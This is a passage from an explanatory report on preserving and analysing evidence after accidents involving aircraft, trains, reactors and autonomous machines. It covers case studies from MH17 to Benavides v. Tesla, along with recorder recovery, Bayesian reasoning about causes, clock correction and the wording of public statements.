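Cloud providers protect data against the loss of a building by keeping copies in other buildings. Amazon divides each region into at least three separate zones, all within 100 kilometres of each other (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). Copies in a second zone work well for an ordinary fire but may not be enough in a war. In the UAE, customers reported outages in two zones, and Amazon advised them to recover from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe.

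### MH17: a crash site in a war zone

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The wreckage fell across about 50 square kilometres of territory held by armed separatists, where fighting continued. Within days the separatists handed both flight recorders to Malaysian officials. The Dutch Safety Board, which took over the investigation from Ukraine, found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the data. Both recordings ended abruptly in level flight, so investigators could tell from them when the aircraft broke up but not which weapon had hit it.

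The board needed the wreckage for that, but could not begin recovering it until November, four months after the crash. It collected more the following spring. By then people had moved some pieces, and others that appeared in early photographs had disappeared. Pictures taken by journalists and international monitors in the first days became the best record of where the parts had fallen.

Those pictures were enough for the board to say in its preliminary report, on 9 September 2014, that a large number of high-energy objects had apparently pierced the aircraft from outside. The lack of access delayed the board and deprived it of some evidence, but it was still able to rebuild the front of the aircraft from recovered pieces and examine metal fragments, including some from the bodies of the cockpit crew. In its final report, on 13 October 2015, the board concluded that the warhead of a Buk surface-to-air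 missile had exploded just outside the cockpit.

### Fukushima Daiichi: radiation

Radiation can close a site for decades. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and knocked out power to its cooling systems and most of its instruments. Operators connected car batteries to restore some readings, but the water gauge in reactor 1 then misled them. It compared the pressure of the water in the reactor with that of a reference column beside it. Heat had probably boiled away water in the column, so the gauge showed water covering much of the fuel when the fuel was already melting.

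Workers could not recalibrate the gauge until May, two months after the earthquake. The plant's owner, TEPCO, could not announce until then that most of the fuel in reactor 1 had probably melted within about 16 hours of the earthquake. It also had trouble tracing some of the contract workers who had been at the plant in March and needed testing for radiation exposure.

Radiation also made outside investigators depend on the company for information about the site. In early 2012, a parliamentary commission wanted to inspect emergency cooling equipment in the reactor 1 building to see whether the earthquake had damaged it before the tsunami arrived. A TEPCO manager told the commission that the area was dark, although it had light, and the commission dropped the visit. A panel that TEPCO appointed later concluded that the manager had been mistaken and had not meant to deceive. In its July 2012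 report, the commission concluded that human failings were the disaster's underlying causes, but it could not rule out earthquake damage to the equipment. Japan's nuclear regulator later inspected the area and, in 2014, rejected the earthquake explanation.

Parts of the reactors remain out of reach. In November 2024 a remote-controlled device retrieved TEPCO's first sample of melted fuel, about 0.7 grams of an estimated 880 tonnes. In July 2025 the company said that large-scale removal would not start before 2037.

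### Wenzhou and Tempi: clearing the wreckage

Accident responders often have to disturb the site. Firefighters cut through carriages to free passengers, and cranes lift wreckage that may have people underneath. In civil aviation, Annex 13 allows responders to move wreckage to free people, prevent fire or remove a danger, and requires the country in charge to preserve evidence that might disappear, for example by photographing it.

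Clearing wreckage is justified when it could save a life, even if it destroys evidence. Once nobody could still be alive in the wreckage, there is much less reason to hurry, and there is usually time to photograph, measure and sample it before moving anything. Destroying wreckage or dumping it where nobody can find it is harder to defend than moving it to a guarded yard.

On 23 July 2011, two high-speed trains collided on a viaduct near Wenzhou in China, killing 40 people. The next day, workers with excavators broke up parts of a wrecked carriage and buried them beside the track. A railway ministry spokesman said he had heard they did this to firm up muddy ground for rescue equipment. That may have been true, but there were other ways to firm up the ground. Rescuers found a two-year-old girl alive in the wreckage about 21 hours after the collision, which made the haste to clear the site look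 worse. After public anger, the authorities dug up the buried parts and took them away for examination.

The burial probably did less harm to the investigation than people feared at the time. The government's report of 28 December 2011 traced the collision to faulty signalling equipment, most of which was not in the carriages. But the burial did lasting damage to public trust, because many people concluded that the ministry was hiding something.

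Clearing the crash site at Tempi in Greece may have removed evidence. A passenger train and a freight train collided head-on there on 28 February 2023, producing a huge fireball, and 57 people died. All sides agree that in the following days crews took away wreckage and soil and spread gravel over the site. The government has said that the crews needed stable ground for the heavy cranes used to search for victims, and it denies any cover-up. Many relatives and their experts believe that the freight train was carrying an undeclared flammable liquid and that the clearance removed the traces.

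Greece's accident investigation body, EODASAAM, published its report on 27 February 2025. It criticised the failure to preserve the site and said it had lost evidence as a result. It could not establish what had fuelled the fireball, but considered an unknown fuel possible. Other experts have argued that silicone oil from the locomotives' transformers could explain it. In 2025 the Greek parliament referred a former deputy minister to judges over his role in clearing the site. He has denied wrongdoing.

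The government's explanation is plausible for the cranes, but it doesn't explain why nobody systematically sampled the soil first, which would probably have taken only hours. That omission could also have been incompetence, since responders looking for bodies may not have thought about the soil's chemistry. On the night of the collision, Greece had no working independent rail investigator who could have asked them to wait. Without the soil, neither the relatives nor the government can prove whether there was an illegal cargo.

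### Checks to make before an accident

Anyone responsible for an autonomous system can check whether a current staff list exists outside the building and off the system's network. The list should name subcontractors' workers and their actual employers, and someone should occasionally compare it with the people who show up. South Korea's plan for its government systems may not help much with this. It puts internal work portals and messaging in the lowest of four grades. Systems in that grade get remote backups but no standby system, and the plan allows until 2030 to finish the work.

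The surest way to find out whether the doors open without the network, and what happens to the badge log when they do, is to switch everything off. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state-owned company, does this at its headquarters, cutting all the power without warning to practise recovering its systems. A similar drill would also show whether anyone has a mechanical key and a paper sign-in sheet.

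The emergency plan should state who may authorise clearance once the rescue is over, and whom that person must consult first. In most cases they should have to consult the safety investigator, who should be required to photograph and sample the site before anyone moves wreckage or soil. The plan also needs to name a deputy, because the person with the authority may be among the injured.

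## The first days: securing evidence and judging early explanations

Evidence disappears fastest in the first hours after an accident, when nobody yet knows which pieces will matter. The people on hand are usually firefighters, police and the operator's own staff. They help most by saving evidence and leaving the explanation to others, because someone who already has a theory tends to collect whatever supports it and neglect the rest. The U.S. Coast Guard's handbook on aviation accidents gives the unit's own first board the job of protecting evidence, not "solving" the accident.

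The order of work matters most when few people are available, because a large team can do several things at once. The NTSB's guidance on what follows an accident (2024) describes a "go-team" whose members lead separate groups on subjects such as operations, human performance, maintenance records and vehicle recorders.

### Making people safe and stopping the overwriting

The NTSB tells emergency responders to secure the scene and preserve evidence after they have finished saving lives, and ICAO's investigation manual stresses the safety of the people working at the site. An autonomous system can be dangerous even when it appears to be off. A drone may start its motors when it regains a signal, a robot arm may resume its task, and a damaged lithium battery can catch fire hours later. Many industrial robots have an emergency stop that cuts power to the motors but leaves the computer running,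 which protects both people and evidence. If responders can't find an emergency stop and somebody is in danger, they should cut all power and accept the loss of data.

Next, someone has to stop the system from recording over the accident. On an airliner this usually means pulling the voice recorder's circuit breaker, which nobody did in time after the Alaska Airlines blowout. Some robots and test cars have a command that locks the current recording. The recorders' status is one of the first arrival items on the NTSB's checklist for the investigator in charge, but by then a 53-minute buffer will probably have overwritten the accident, so the operator's staff have to know how to stop the recording themselves.

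### Whether to cut the power

If the machine has no command to stop recording, cutting the power will keep its ring buffer from being overwritten but will also clear the volatile memory.

| Action | What it saves | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the recording and leave the computer on | The ring buffer and the memory | The memory keeps changing until someone copies it |
| Copy the memory, then cut the power | Both, if the copy is quick enough | The ring buffer, if the copy is slow |
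| Cut the power at once | Whatever is left in the ring buffer | The memory, any entries still in the cache, and sometimes the key to encrypted storage |

The choice depends on how much time is left. The 64-gigabyte buffer in the earlier example still holds the ten minutes before the accident if someone stops it within 43 minutes. Suppose a technician reaches the machine after 30 minutes and wants to copy 32 gigabytes of memory first. At 100 megabytes a second, the copy takes a little over five minutes, which leaves time to stop the buffer. At 20 megabytes a second, it takes almost 27 minutes, and by then the accident and everything before it have been overwritten.

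In the second case it is usually better to cut the power. The buffer holds camera footage from the minutes before the accident, while a program that has kept running for half an hour has probably replaced much of what was in its memory. If the program has frozen, it is usually better to leave the power on, because its memory may still be as it was at the moment of failure, and investigators could learn more from it than from the footage.

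In *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (2002), Dominique Brezinski and Tom Killalea give the standard computer security advice to collect the most short-lived data first and leave the computer on until collection is complete. They were writing about hacked computers, which don't normally overwrite their own disks within the hour. A machine with a ring buffer keeps recording over its oldest data, so leaving it on could erase the recording of the accident.

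Copying memory is imperfect because the copying program uses some of that memory and other programs keep changing the rest, so different parts of the copy come from slightly different moments. The copy should go to an external drive, because writing it to the machine's own storage could overwrite other evidence.

Nobody should restart the machine until the copy is finished. A restart clears the memory and may install a pending update. Operators are often under pressure to restart anyway, particularly in a hospital or on a railway. The best solution is to put a spare unit into service and set the failed one aside. If there is no spare and people depend on the service, even a partial copy and photographs of the screen are worth having before the restart.

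### Software, site and suppliers

Investigators need the exact software that was running, including its settings, maps and any learned model. To keep an update from changing it, they can either ask the manufacturer to block remote updates or disconnect the machine from the network. Disconnecting is more certain, but the machine may have unsent telemetry, and some systems switch to a different mode when they lose their connection, so investigators should check for both first.

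If other machines in the fleet could have the same fault, the manufacturer should ground or repair them, even though a repair changes the evidence. It can first archive the version it is replacing and keep one unrepaired machine out of service for testing.

Investigators calculate a file's hash, a short string of characters derived from its contents, so they can show later that nobody has altered the file. Changing a single bit produces a completely different hash. The hash can reveal only changes made after it was calculated, so it cannot show that the file was genuine beforehand.

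Before anyone moves anything, someone should photograph the whole scene, then each object in place, then the switches, warning lights and screens. A photograph of the machine's clock beside an accurate one will help investigators compare the times in different records later. Some evidence will be lost if it isn't collected before the full survey is finished. Under the NTSB's checklist, the investigator in charge orders the collection of perishable evidence, such as paperwork and ice shapes. Ice on a wing melts within hours. For an autonomous vehicle, the equivalent might be mud on a camera lens. The mud could explain why the vehicle missed an obstacle, but a responder trying to help might wipe it off.

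Much of the evidence is away from the scene, as the Coast Guard's handbook warns its boards, and many companies automatically delete logs after a few weeks. Investigators should ask each supplier in writing to suspend deletion for a stated period and to send a copy of the logs, since a fire could still destroy files that only the supplier holds. Even if a law already requires the supplier to keep its logs, investigators can use the request to specify which ones matter.

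The company under investigation also has to keep its own records. According to Mondaq's *Factual phase of NTSB investigations*, a legal commentary for companies, one of the lawyers' first tasks is to issue a broad legal hold, which tells staff not to delete anything relevant, including email. The hold usually expands to cover more people. The commentary also suggests considering an outside firm to copy the data. This protects the company in court and helps investigators, who would otherwise have to trust a copy made by the people whose work is in question.

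### Interviews and the evidence log

Investigators should interview witnesses separately, before they can pick up details from each other, and as early as their condition allows. It is best to ask first for an uninterrupted account, before the witness has seen any video or logs, because someone who has watched a recording may describe it rather than what they remember. A witness who is in shock or wants a lawyer can give a short account on the first day and a longer one later.

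From the first minute, someone should also keep a log of everything people do to the evidence. The log should include the chain of custody, which records who held each item, when, and what they did to it. A useful entry might read, "14:20, site technician restarted the control computer to see whether it would respond." Without that entry, an investigator could spend weeks treating the restart as part of the accident. The log should be good enough to use in court, because an accident can turn out to be a crime. The NTSB defers to law enforcement when it finds evidence of criminal intent.

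### Why several causes can fit the first evidence

A team can do all this well and still not know the cause, because the first evidence usually fits several causes about equally well. David Jack Kenny gives a simple example in *Not what you might think*, an article for the American pilots' association AOPA. A loss of engine thrust does little to show whether part of the engine broke, the ignition or fuel system failed, the tanks ran empty, the fuel was contaminated, or ice or debris blocked the air intake.

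Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, puts a number on how much a piece of evidence should change one's mind:

P(cause | evidence) = P(cause) × P(evidence | cause) ÷ P(evidence)

P(cause) is the prior, the probability of the cause before considering the evidence. P(evidence | cause) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing that evidence if the cause is the true one. Dividing by P(evidence), the sum of prior times likelihood over all the causes, makes the resulting probabilities add up to one.

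Suppose a delivery drone crashes shortly after its control room loses the signal. Based on earlier accidents, investigators estimate a 0.40 chance of a software fault, 0.30 of operator error, 0.20 of hardware failure and 0.10 of deliberate interference, such as jamming. All four would quite often lead to a lost signal. Two days later, the team recovers a log showing that the flight computer recorded an internal error and restarted in mid-air, with normal power and no command from the operator. A software fault would often produce such a log and the other causes rarely would, although jamming could sometimes feed the program data that makes it fail.

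| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of the lost signal | After the lost signal | Likelihood of the log | After the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Operator | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Hardware | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Interference | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

For a software fault, multiplying the initial probability by the likelihood of a lost signal gives 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32. The products for all four explanations add up to 0.83, so the updated probability of a software fault is 0.32 ÷ 0.83, or about 0.39. The lost signal would probably lead the news, but it barely changes the investigators' estimates. How far evidence shifts the odds between two explanations depends on the ratio of its likelihoods under each. A lost signal is equally likely after a software fault and an operator's mistake, so the odds between those two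 stay at 4 to 3. The log is nine times as likely after a software fault as after an operator's mistake, which moves the odds to 12 to 1.

Even then, there is a 15 per cent chance that the cause was something else, which is too high for a published finding. The result also depends on the prior. If the investigators had started with a probability of 0.10 for software and divided the rest among the other causes in the same proportions, the same two pieces of evidence would have raised that probability to only 0.48.

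Investigators rarely have reliable numbers to put into the rule, but it is useful for spotting mistakes. Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the cause, so three news stories based on one leaked memo count as one piece of evidence. A cause left off the list has a probability of zero, and nothing in the log can raise it, which is a good reason to reserve some probability for "something else".

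A plausible assumption is also easy to mistake for evidence. Kenny describes a Pilatus PC-12, a small turboprop, that broke up over Florida. Its autopilot had disconnected, and the pilot was so busy trying to fix it that he didn't notice the aircraft entering a dive. His attempt to recover then broke the aircraft apart. Early reports had focused on the thunderstorms across the planned route, but the aircraft never got close to one. Kenny chose cases in which the first impression was wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

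### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait shortly after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the U.S. air campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived.

Rogoway and Altman's running account on the defence news site TWZ, *Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles Shot Down By Friendly Fire* (2026), began with videos of a single burning F-15. They did not know whose it was, since the United States, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar all fly the type. They mentioned unconfirmed reports of friendly fire but did not rule out mechanical failure. Three hours after the losses, they passed on claims that two aircraft had been lost. A crew member's helmet then pointed to an American squadron, and after about four hours Kuwait's defence ministry said that "several" U.S. aircraft had crashed.

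U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, gave the official count of three after about seven hours. Its *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) first called the loss an "apparent" friendly fire incident. The next paragraph stated without qualification that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake, then added that the cause was under investigation. A few hours later, the top U.S. military officer, General Dan Caine, ruled out enemy fire.

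"Air defences" can mean either ground missile batteries or fighter aircraft, and early rumours blamed a ground battery. Within two days, The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Ryan wrote in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* that Air & Space Forces Magazine's sources also said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was involved. The two accounts may not be independent, because both sets of sources could have seen the same preliminary report.

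The physical evidence is more helpful because it fits one explanation better than the other. One F-15E had lost its vertical tails and was burning at the back, and everybody survived. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible...* (2026) argued that this looked more like the work of small missiles fired from behind than of the heavier missiles most ground systems use, though it could not rule those out. A video that emerged later that week appears to show an F/A-18 close to a damaged F-15E. If it is genuine, it is strong evidence that a fighter was responsible.

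TWZ could not independently confirm the report at first. By 6 March, in the TWZ article *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, Newdick (2026) was treating the F/A-18's responsibility as established, while still warning that nobody had authenticated the new video. The F/A-18 may well prove to be responsible, but readers could easily have missed that no official had confirmed it.

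Knowing which aircraft fired would still not explain why it fired. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that he had "genuinely no idea" how someone could make this mistake at such close range. He thought a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot towards the wrong aircraft, but found even that close to implausible. An accidental launch could explain one loss, but hardly three. Another pilot suggested that the attack might have been deliberate, which Newdick thought was possible on the evidence but hard to believe.

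*Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) describes an explanation Iran offered in June, when three masked pilots were interviewed on state television. They said they had flown two F-5 fighters to Kuwait at under 50 feet and bombed a U.S. Army base, and that the raid so confused the Kuwaitis that one of their fighters shot down the F-15s. The story would help explain the mistake, since it is easier to confuse an F-15 with an enemy fighter than with a slow drone. CENTCOM had also mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft that morning. But the pilots had an obvious interest in claiming credit, and they spoke three months after the F/A-18 report appeared, so their agreement with it adds little support. Binnie described the claim that one F/A-18 shot down all three jets as still uncorroborated.

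As of 6 December 2026, nine months after the losses, no official finding on the cause had appeared. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still relied on CENTCOM's first statement about the three jets. The Research Service has no access to classified damage assessments, according to Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026), so the military may know more than it has published.

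The delay is not unusual in itself. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026) came 347 days after a remotely piloted Reaper crashed, and Little's *KC-46A aircraft accident investigation report released* (2026) came 339 days after a refuelling accident. Neither case required the Air Force to agree on an account with an ally whose forces had fired on its crews.

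### Whether to explain an accident early

Investigators, companies and governments disagree about how much to tell the public before they know the cause. One argument for restraint is that early claims can harm people who cannot respond. Kenny is especially critical of speculation about dead pilots. The suggestion that the Kuwaiti pilot attacked on purpose has the same problem, since it accuses an identifiable person of a serious crime without direct evidence.

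Early claims can also bias the investigators. Once an agency has named a cause, changing its mind looks like incompetence or a cover-up, so it has a motive to interpret new evidence as support for its first explanation. Hearing the claim may also alter witnesses' memories. Because of these risks, the NTSB can penalise companies that speculate publicly about causes while helping with its investigations. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to its information on the Alaska Airlines accident after the company discussed possible causes with reporters.

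People speculate about an accident even when officials withhold information. After an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, the Army withheld the name of one of the helicopter's crew at her family's request. Social media users misidentified her as another pilot, who had not been on board and had to post a video to show that she was alive.

Something similar happened on a larger scale after an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. The military said only that it was investigating. President Trump told reporters that the jet might have had a fault but that "maybe it was hit". Iran's armed forces blamed another American F-16, while an Iranian news agency credited Iran's own air defences, according to Reuters' *US F-16 pilot in good condition after fighter downed near Iran* (2026). Two days later, CENTCOM announced a preliminary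 finding that another U.S. aircraft had targeted the jet by mistake, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The finding supported the Iranian armed forces' claim that an American aircraft was responsible, but outsiders could not have known beforehand which Iranian account to believe.

The aviation journalist Christine Negroni defends early analysis by outsiders. After a chartered jet carrying a Brazilian football team crashed in Colombia in 2016, she compared the jet's range of about 2,000 miles with the 1,800-mile route and reported that the jet might have run out of fuel. Investigators later found that it had. She also points out that official explanations can be wrong. The first inquiry into the 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand flight on Mount Erebus in Antarctica blamed the pilots. A royal commission later found that the airline had changed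 the route in the aircraft's computer without telling them.

Negroni selects cases where outsiders were right, much as Kenny selects cases where they were wrong. Her fuel calculation is still a good model because she presented it as a possibility and anyone could check it. An outsider who makes a mistake in this way does limited damage, but an official can distort the whole inquiry, so it seems reasonable to expect more restraint from investigators than from journalists.

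People who still face a known danger should be warned about it even before the cause of an accident is settled. Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. Just over a week later, Boeing and the U.S. regulator warned pilots that false readings from a sensor could force the aircraft's nose down. The warning proved inadequate, and a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March. Even so, it would have been indefensible to say nothing until Indonesia published its final report in October 2019.

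### How to word a first statement

The first statement often has to be ready before anyone has examined the evidence. The NTSB tells its lead investigators to prepare brief notes in case they have to hold a press conference as soon as they arrive. For the invented drone crash, the operator might write:

> At 14:05 today one of our delivery drones crashed in a supermarket car park. One person has minor injuries. Our control room lost the drone's signal about 20 seconds before the crash. We do not know why we lost the signal, or whether losing it caused the crash. We have not ruled out a software or hardware fault, a mistake by our staff, or interference. We are copying the drone's memory and have asked the mobile network for its records. We have grounded our other drones of this type as a precaution. The national accident investigator is in charge of the inquiry. We will publish an update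 by noon tomorrow, even if we have learned nothing new.

The statement's first paragraph contains only what the operator knows, the second what it doesn't know, and the third what it is checking. The statement gives the order of events without implying that the lost signal caused the crash. It also avoids the phrase "no evidence of interference", which readers would take to mean that someone had looked and found nothing, when nobody has looked yet.

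CENTCOM's statement on the F-15Es would have been clearer if it had given the basis for blaming Kuwaiti air defences. CENTCOM said that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident, but not whether Kuwait had admitted firing or the Americans had inferred it from their own data. It could also have said whether it knew what kind of weapon hit the jets. A general term like Amazon's "objects" is defensible when nobody knows more, but readers could take "air defences" to mean a ground battery.

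Wording can also suggest a cause. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reported that after the F-16 loss in December, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The new term sounds like an error in choosing or aiming at a target, but a missile can also leave a correctly chosen target and follow another aircraft. "Friendly fire" only identifies which side fired, so it is the safer term until an investigation has settled which of these happened.

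Some claims in a first statement will turn out to be wrong. Publishing a dated correction beside the original is better than replacing the text without notice. Rogoway and Altman kept their early expressions of uncertainty on the page under a headline that gave the final count, so readers can still see what they knew at each hour.

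## Reading damaged recorders and putting all records on one clock

Investigators may not be able to read a recorder even after they have secured it. A laboratory has to get the data out of damaged hardware, convert it into measurements and work out when each event happened. Investigators can mistake an error at any of these stages for a fact about the accident.

### Getting the data out

An aircraft's recorder stores its data on memory chips inside an armoured, insulated capsule. The power supply and connectors have much less protection, so the chips often survive when the recorder no longer works. After the Jeju Air crash, South Korean investigators sent the flight data recorder to the NTSB in Washington because it had lost a connector.

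When divers bring up a recorder from the sea, the recovery team keeps it in fresh water until it reaches the laboratory, because salt and air together corrode the circuits. Technicians open the capsule, rinse the circuit board with purified water and dry it at a low temperature, often in a vacuum oven. They look for cracks and short circuits before connecting power, since a current through a damp board could destroy the chips.

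If the board is sound, technicians can connect it to an intact recorder of the same model and download the data. If it isn't, they may unsolder the memory chips and move them to a working board. Unsoldering is riskier because flash memory holds each bit as an electric charge, which can leak away when the chip gets hot. A recorder may also spread its data across several chips, so technicians have to read them in the right order. Some car computers encrypt their memory with a key that stays in the main processor, so the memory chips are unreadable without that processor.

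Next, technicians copy every bit, including areas the computer lists as empty. Deleting a file usually removes only the entry that points to it, and the contents remain until something overwrites them. A complete copy can therefore contain files that an ordinary download would miss. Many chips also store an error-correcting code, extra bits that let software repair small errors and identify blocks too damaged to trust. Technicians hash the finished copy and do all further work on duplicates.

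To catch tampering that happens before investigators take their hash, Hoque and Hasan, in *AVGuard*, propose a way for an automated vehicle to protect its logs from the start. The vehicle calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash together:

hash of entry 500 = H(entry 500, hash of entry 499)

Altering entry 500 changes its hash and every later one. The vehicle's manufacturer signs the entries, and the system publishes the chain on the web at the end of each day. Until then, a dishonest manufacturer could alter an entry, sign it again and recalculate the rest. The system also prepares the chain for publication only after the vehicle reaches its destination, and a vehicle that crashes may never get there. Sending out the latest hash every few seconds would solve both problems, and a hash is small enough to send over even a slow link.

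### Turning bits into measurements

The copy is a long row of ones and zeros. To read it, investigators need a data map, which shows which bits hold each measurement and how to convert them into ordinary units. Suppose an aircraft records its speed as the 12 bits 010010110000, which is the number 1,200. If the map gives steps of 0.125 knots, the speed was 150 knots. If investigators mistakenly use the map for another version of the aircraft, with steps of 0.1 knots, they get 120 knots. An aircraft could fly at either speed, so the wrong answer doesn't look suspicious.

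Some decoding mistakes are easier to spot because they produce impossible values. Computers often store negative numbers in a form that software can misread as large positive numbers. For example, the 12 bits 111111110110 can mean either −10 or 4,086. If they record an aircraft's pitch in tenths of a degree, the correct reading puts the nose one degree below the horizon, and the misreading puts it at 408.6 degrees.

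A map becomes inaccurate if it isn't revised when an operator adds a sensor or a manufacturer updates the software. If the map is missing, investigators can try to rebuild it by looking for bits that behave like a known measurement, such as a number that climbs after takeoff and returns to its starting value after landing.

They then test the result against physical relations. Acceleration has to match the change in speed. An aircraft on the runway should have the runway's heading. In a steady, level turn, bank angle and speed determine how quickly the heading changes:

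rate of turn = *g* × tan(bank angle) ÷ speed

An aircraft flying at 100 metres a second in a 30-degree bank should change heading by about 3.2 degrees a second. If the decoded heading changes by only 1.5 degrees a second, at least one of the three measurements is probably wrong. A bank of 15 degrees would fit, which suggests that someone has doubled the scale for bank angle.

These tests can miss an error that affects two measurements equally. If the map makes a car's speed and acceleration both 20 per cent too low, the two values still agree. Investigators need evidence from outside the log to catch this, such as video of the car passing two lamp posts a known distance apart.

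### Correcting the clocks

Each device also keeps its own time. Its clock may start from the wrong time, which gives it an offset, and it may run fast or slow, which is called drift. If the drift is steady, a straight line corrects both:

true time = *a* + *b* × logged time

Here *a* is the true time when the log reads zero, and *b* is the number of true seconds in each logged second. Investigators can calculate *a* and *b* from two events that both the device and a more accurate clock recorded.

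Suppose a drone's log counts the seconds since the drone started up. The log shows sharp turns at 100.0 and 400.0 seconds, which a radar with an accurate clock recorded at 12:00:05.0 and 12:05:05.6. The turns were 300.6 seconds apart by the radar and 300.0 by the log, so *b*, the number of true seconds per logged second, is 300.6 ÷ 300.0, or 1.002. That makes *a*, the true time when the log read zero, 11:58:24.8. A log entry at 250.0 seconds came 150.0 logged seconds, or 150.3 true seconds, after the first turn, so its true time is 12:02:35.3.

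| Log entry | Correcting the offset only | Correcting offset and drift |
|---|---|---|
| 100.0 s | 12:00:05.0 | 12:00:05.0 |
| 250.0 s | 12:02:35.0 | 12:02:35.3 |
| 400.0 s | 12:05:05.0 | 12:05:05.6 |

Correcting only the offset leaves an error of 0.6 seconds at the second turn. Suppose the control room, whose clock agrees with the radar, logged an operator's command to turn at 12:05:05.2. The drone turned 0.4 seconds after the command, but with only the offset corrected, it appears to have turned 0.2 seconds before it. Investigators could then spend weeks looking for a software fault that made the drone turn without a command.

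A drift of 0.2 per cent is large. An ordinary quartz clock might gain or lose only a second or two a day. That drift hardly matters over five minutes, but it does matter if the last reliable match was the day before.

The matches also contain errors. A radar that sweeps once every four seconds can miss the start of a turn by several seconds, so investigators prefer events that can be timed more exactly. In aviation, a radio call is useful because the cockpit voice recorder and the air traffic control tape both contain the same words. If each match in the drone example could be wrong by 0.1 seconds, an entry between them would also be off by at most 0.1 seconds. An entry at 700 seconds, well beyond the second match, could be off by 0.3 seconds. It is therefore best to choose matches on either side of the critical moments and to leave a third out of the fit so that it can be used to test the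 line.

If the device restarted or corrected its clock partway through, investigators need a separate line for each stretch instead of a single line. They also need to know what event each timestamp marks and which time standard it uses. A camera image's timestamp may mark when the computer finished processing the image rather than when the camera took it. GPS time is currently 18 seconds ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of civil time.

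### Data that only its maker can read

A laboratory can do all this and still lack the map if the manufacturer hasn't published it. Claims Journal's *Tesla Crashes Highlight 'Black Box' Challenge for Investigations* reported that in the United States in early 2020, investigators could read a car's event data recorder with widely available tools, but only the manufacturer could read the data on how its automated driving features had behaved. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the NTSB found that the 15 measurements then required of event data recorders could not show who or what had been controlling a car. It had to rely on Tesla's data to learn that Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, was on.

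A manufacturer can also leave investigators short of data without refusing any request. In October 2021 the Netherlands Forensic Institute, a government laboratory, announced that it had decoded Tesla's driving logs by reverse engineering, or working out the format from the data. Holderith (2021), in *Dutch Forensic Lab Hacks a Tesla, Finds Crash Data Automaker Didn't Share*, described the collision behind this work, in which a Tesla on Autopilot was following another car closely in heavy traffic and hit it when that car braked suddenly. The logs showed that the Tesla had warned its driver to take over, but too late for the driver to stop.

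The institute found far more data than investigators had known about. In response to earlier requests, Tesla had provided only the signals investigators asked for, and only for the period they specified. The company may simply have answered the question, though the article's title suggests concealment. Either way, investigators didn't get the other data because they could not request signals they didn't know existed.

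### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through the junction at 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

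McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, so the outline of the crash was known that night. The car's part in it took much longer to establish. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts that both sides eventually accepted. Autopilot limited itself to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but McGee had overridden the limit by pressing the accelerator. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound a warning or brake.

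Much of the detail came from a "snapshot", a package of video and other data that a Tesla assembles after a crash and sends to the company. The car uploaded it within about three minutes. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and that the car then automatically marked its own copy for deletion.

About two months later, David Riso, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator, took the computers that ran the car's central screen and Autopilot to a Tesla service centre. A technician gave him some data and said it was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that he had. Switching it on could have started a software update that overwrote the snapshot.

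Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) adds, citing the trial transcripts, that a Tesla lawyer had told Riso what to write in his request for data. Riso got call logs and an owner's manual but no data from the Autopilot computer. Electrek presents all this as a deliberate cover-up.

Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. When they asked for the crash data in May 2023, Tesla found video from the front camera and some diagnostic logs but no snapshot. It had searched its indexes for the car's identification numbers, and when nothing came up, it concluded that the car had never sent one. That inference is weak because a file can be on a server without being in the index.

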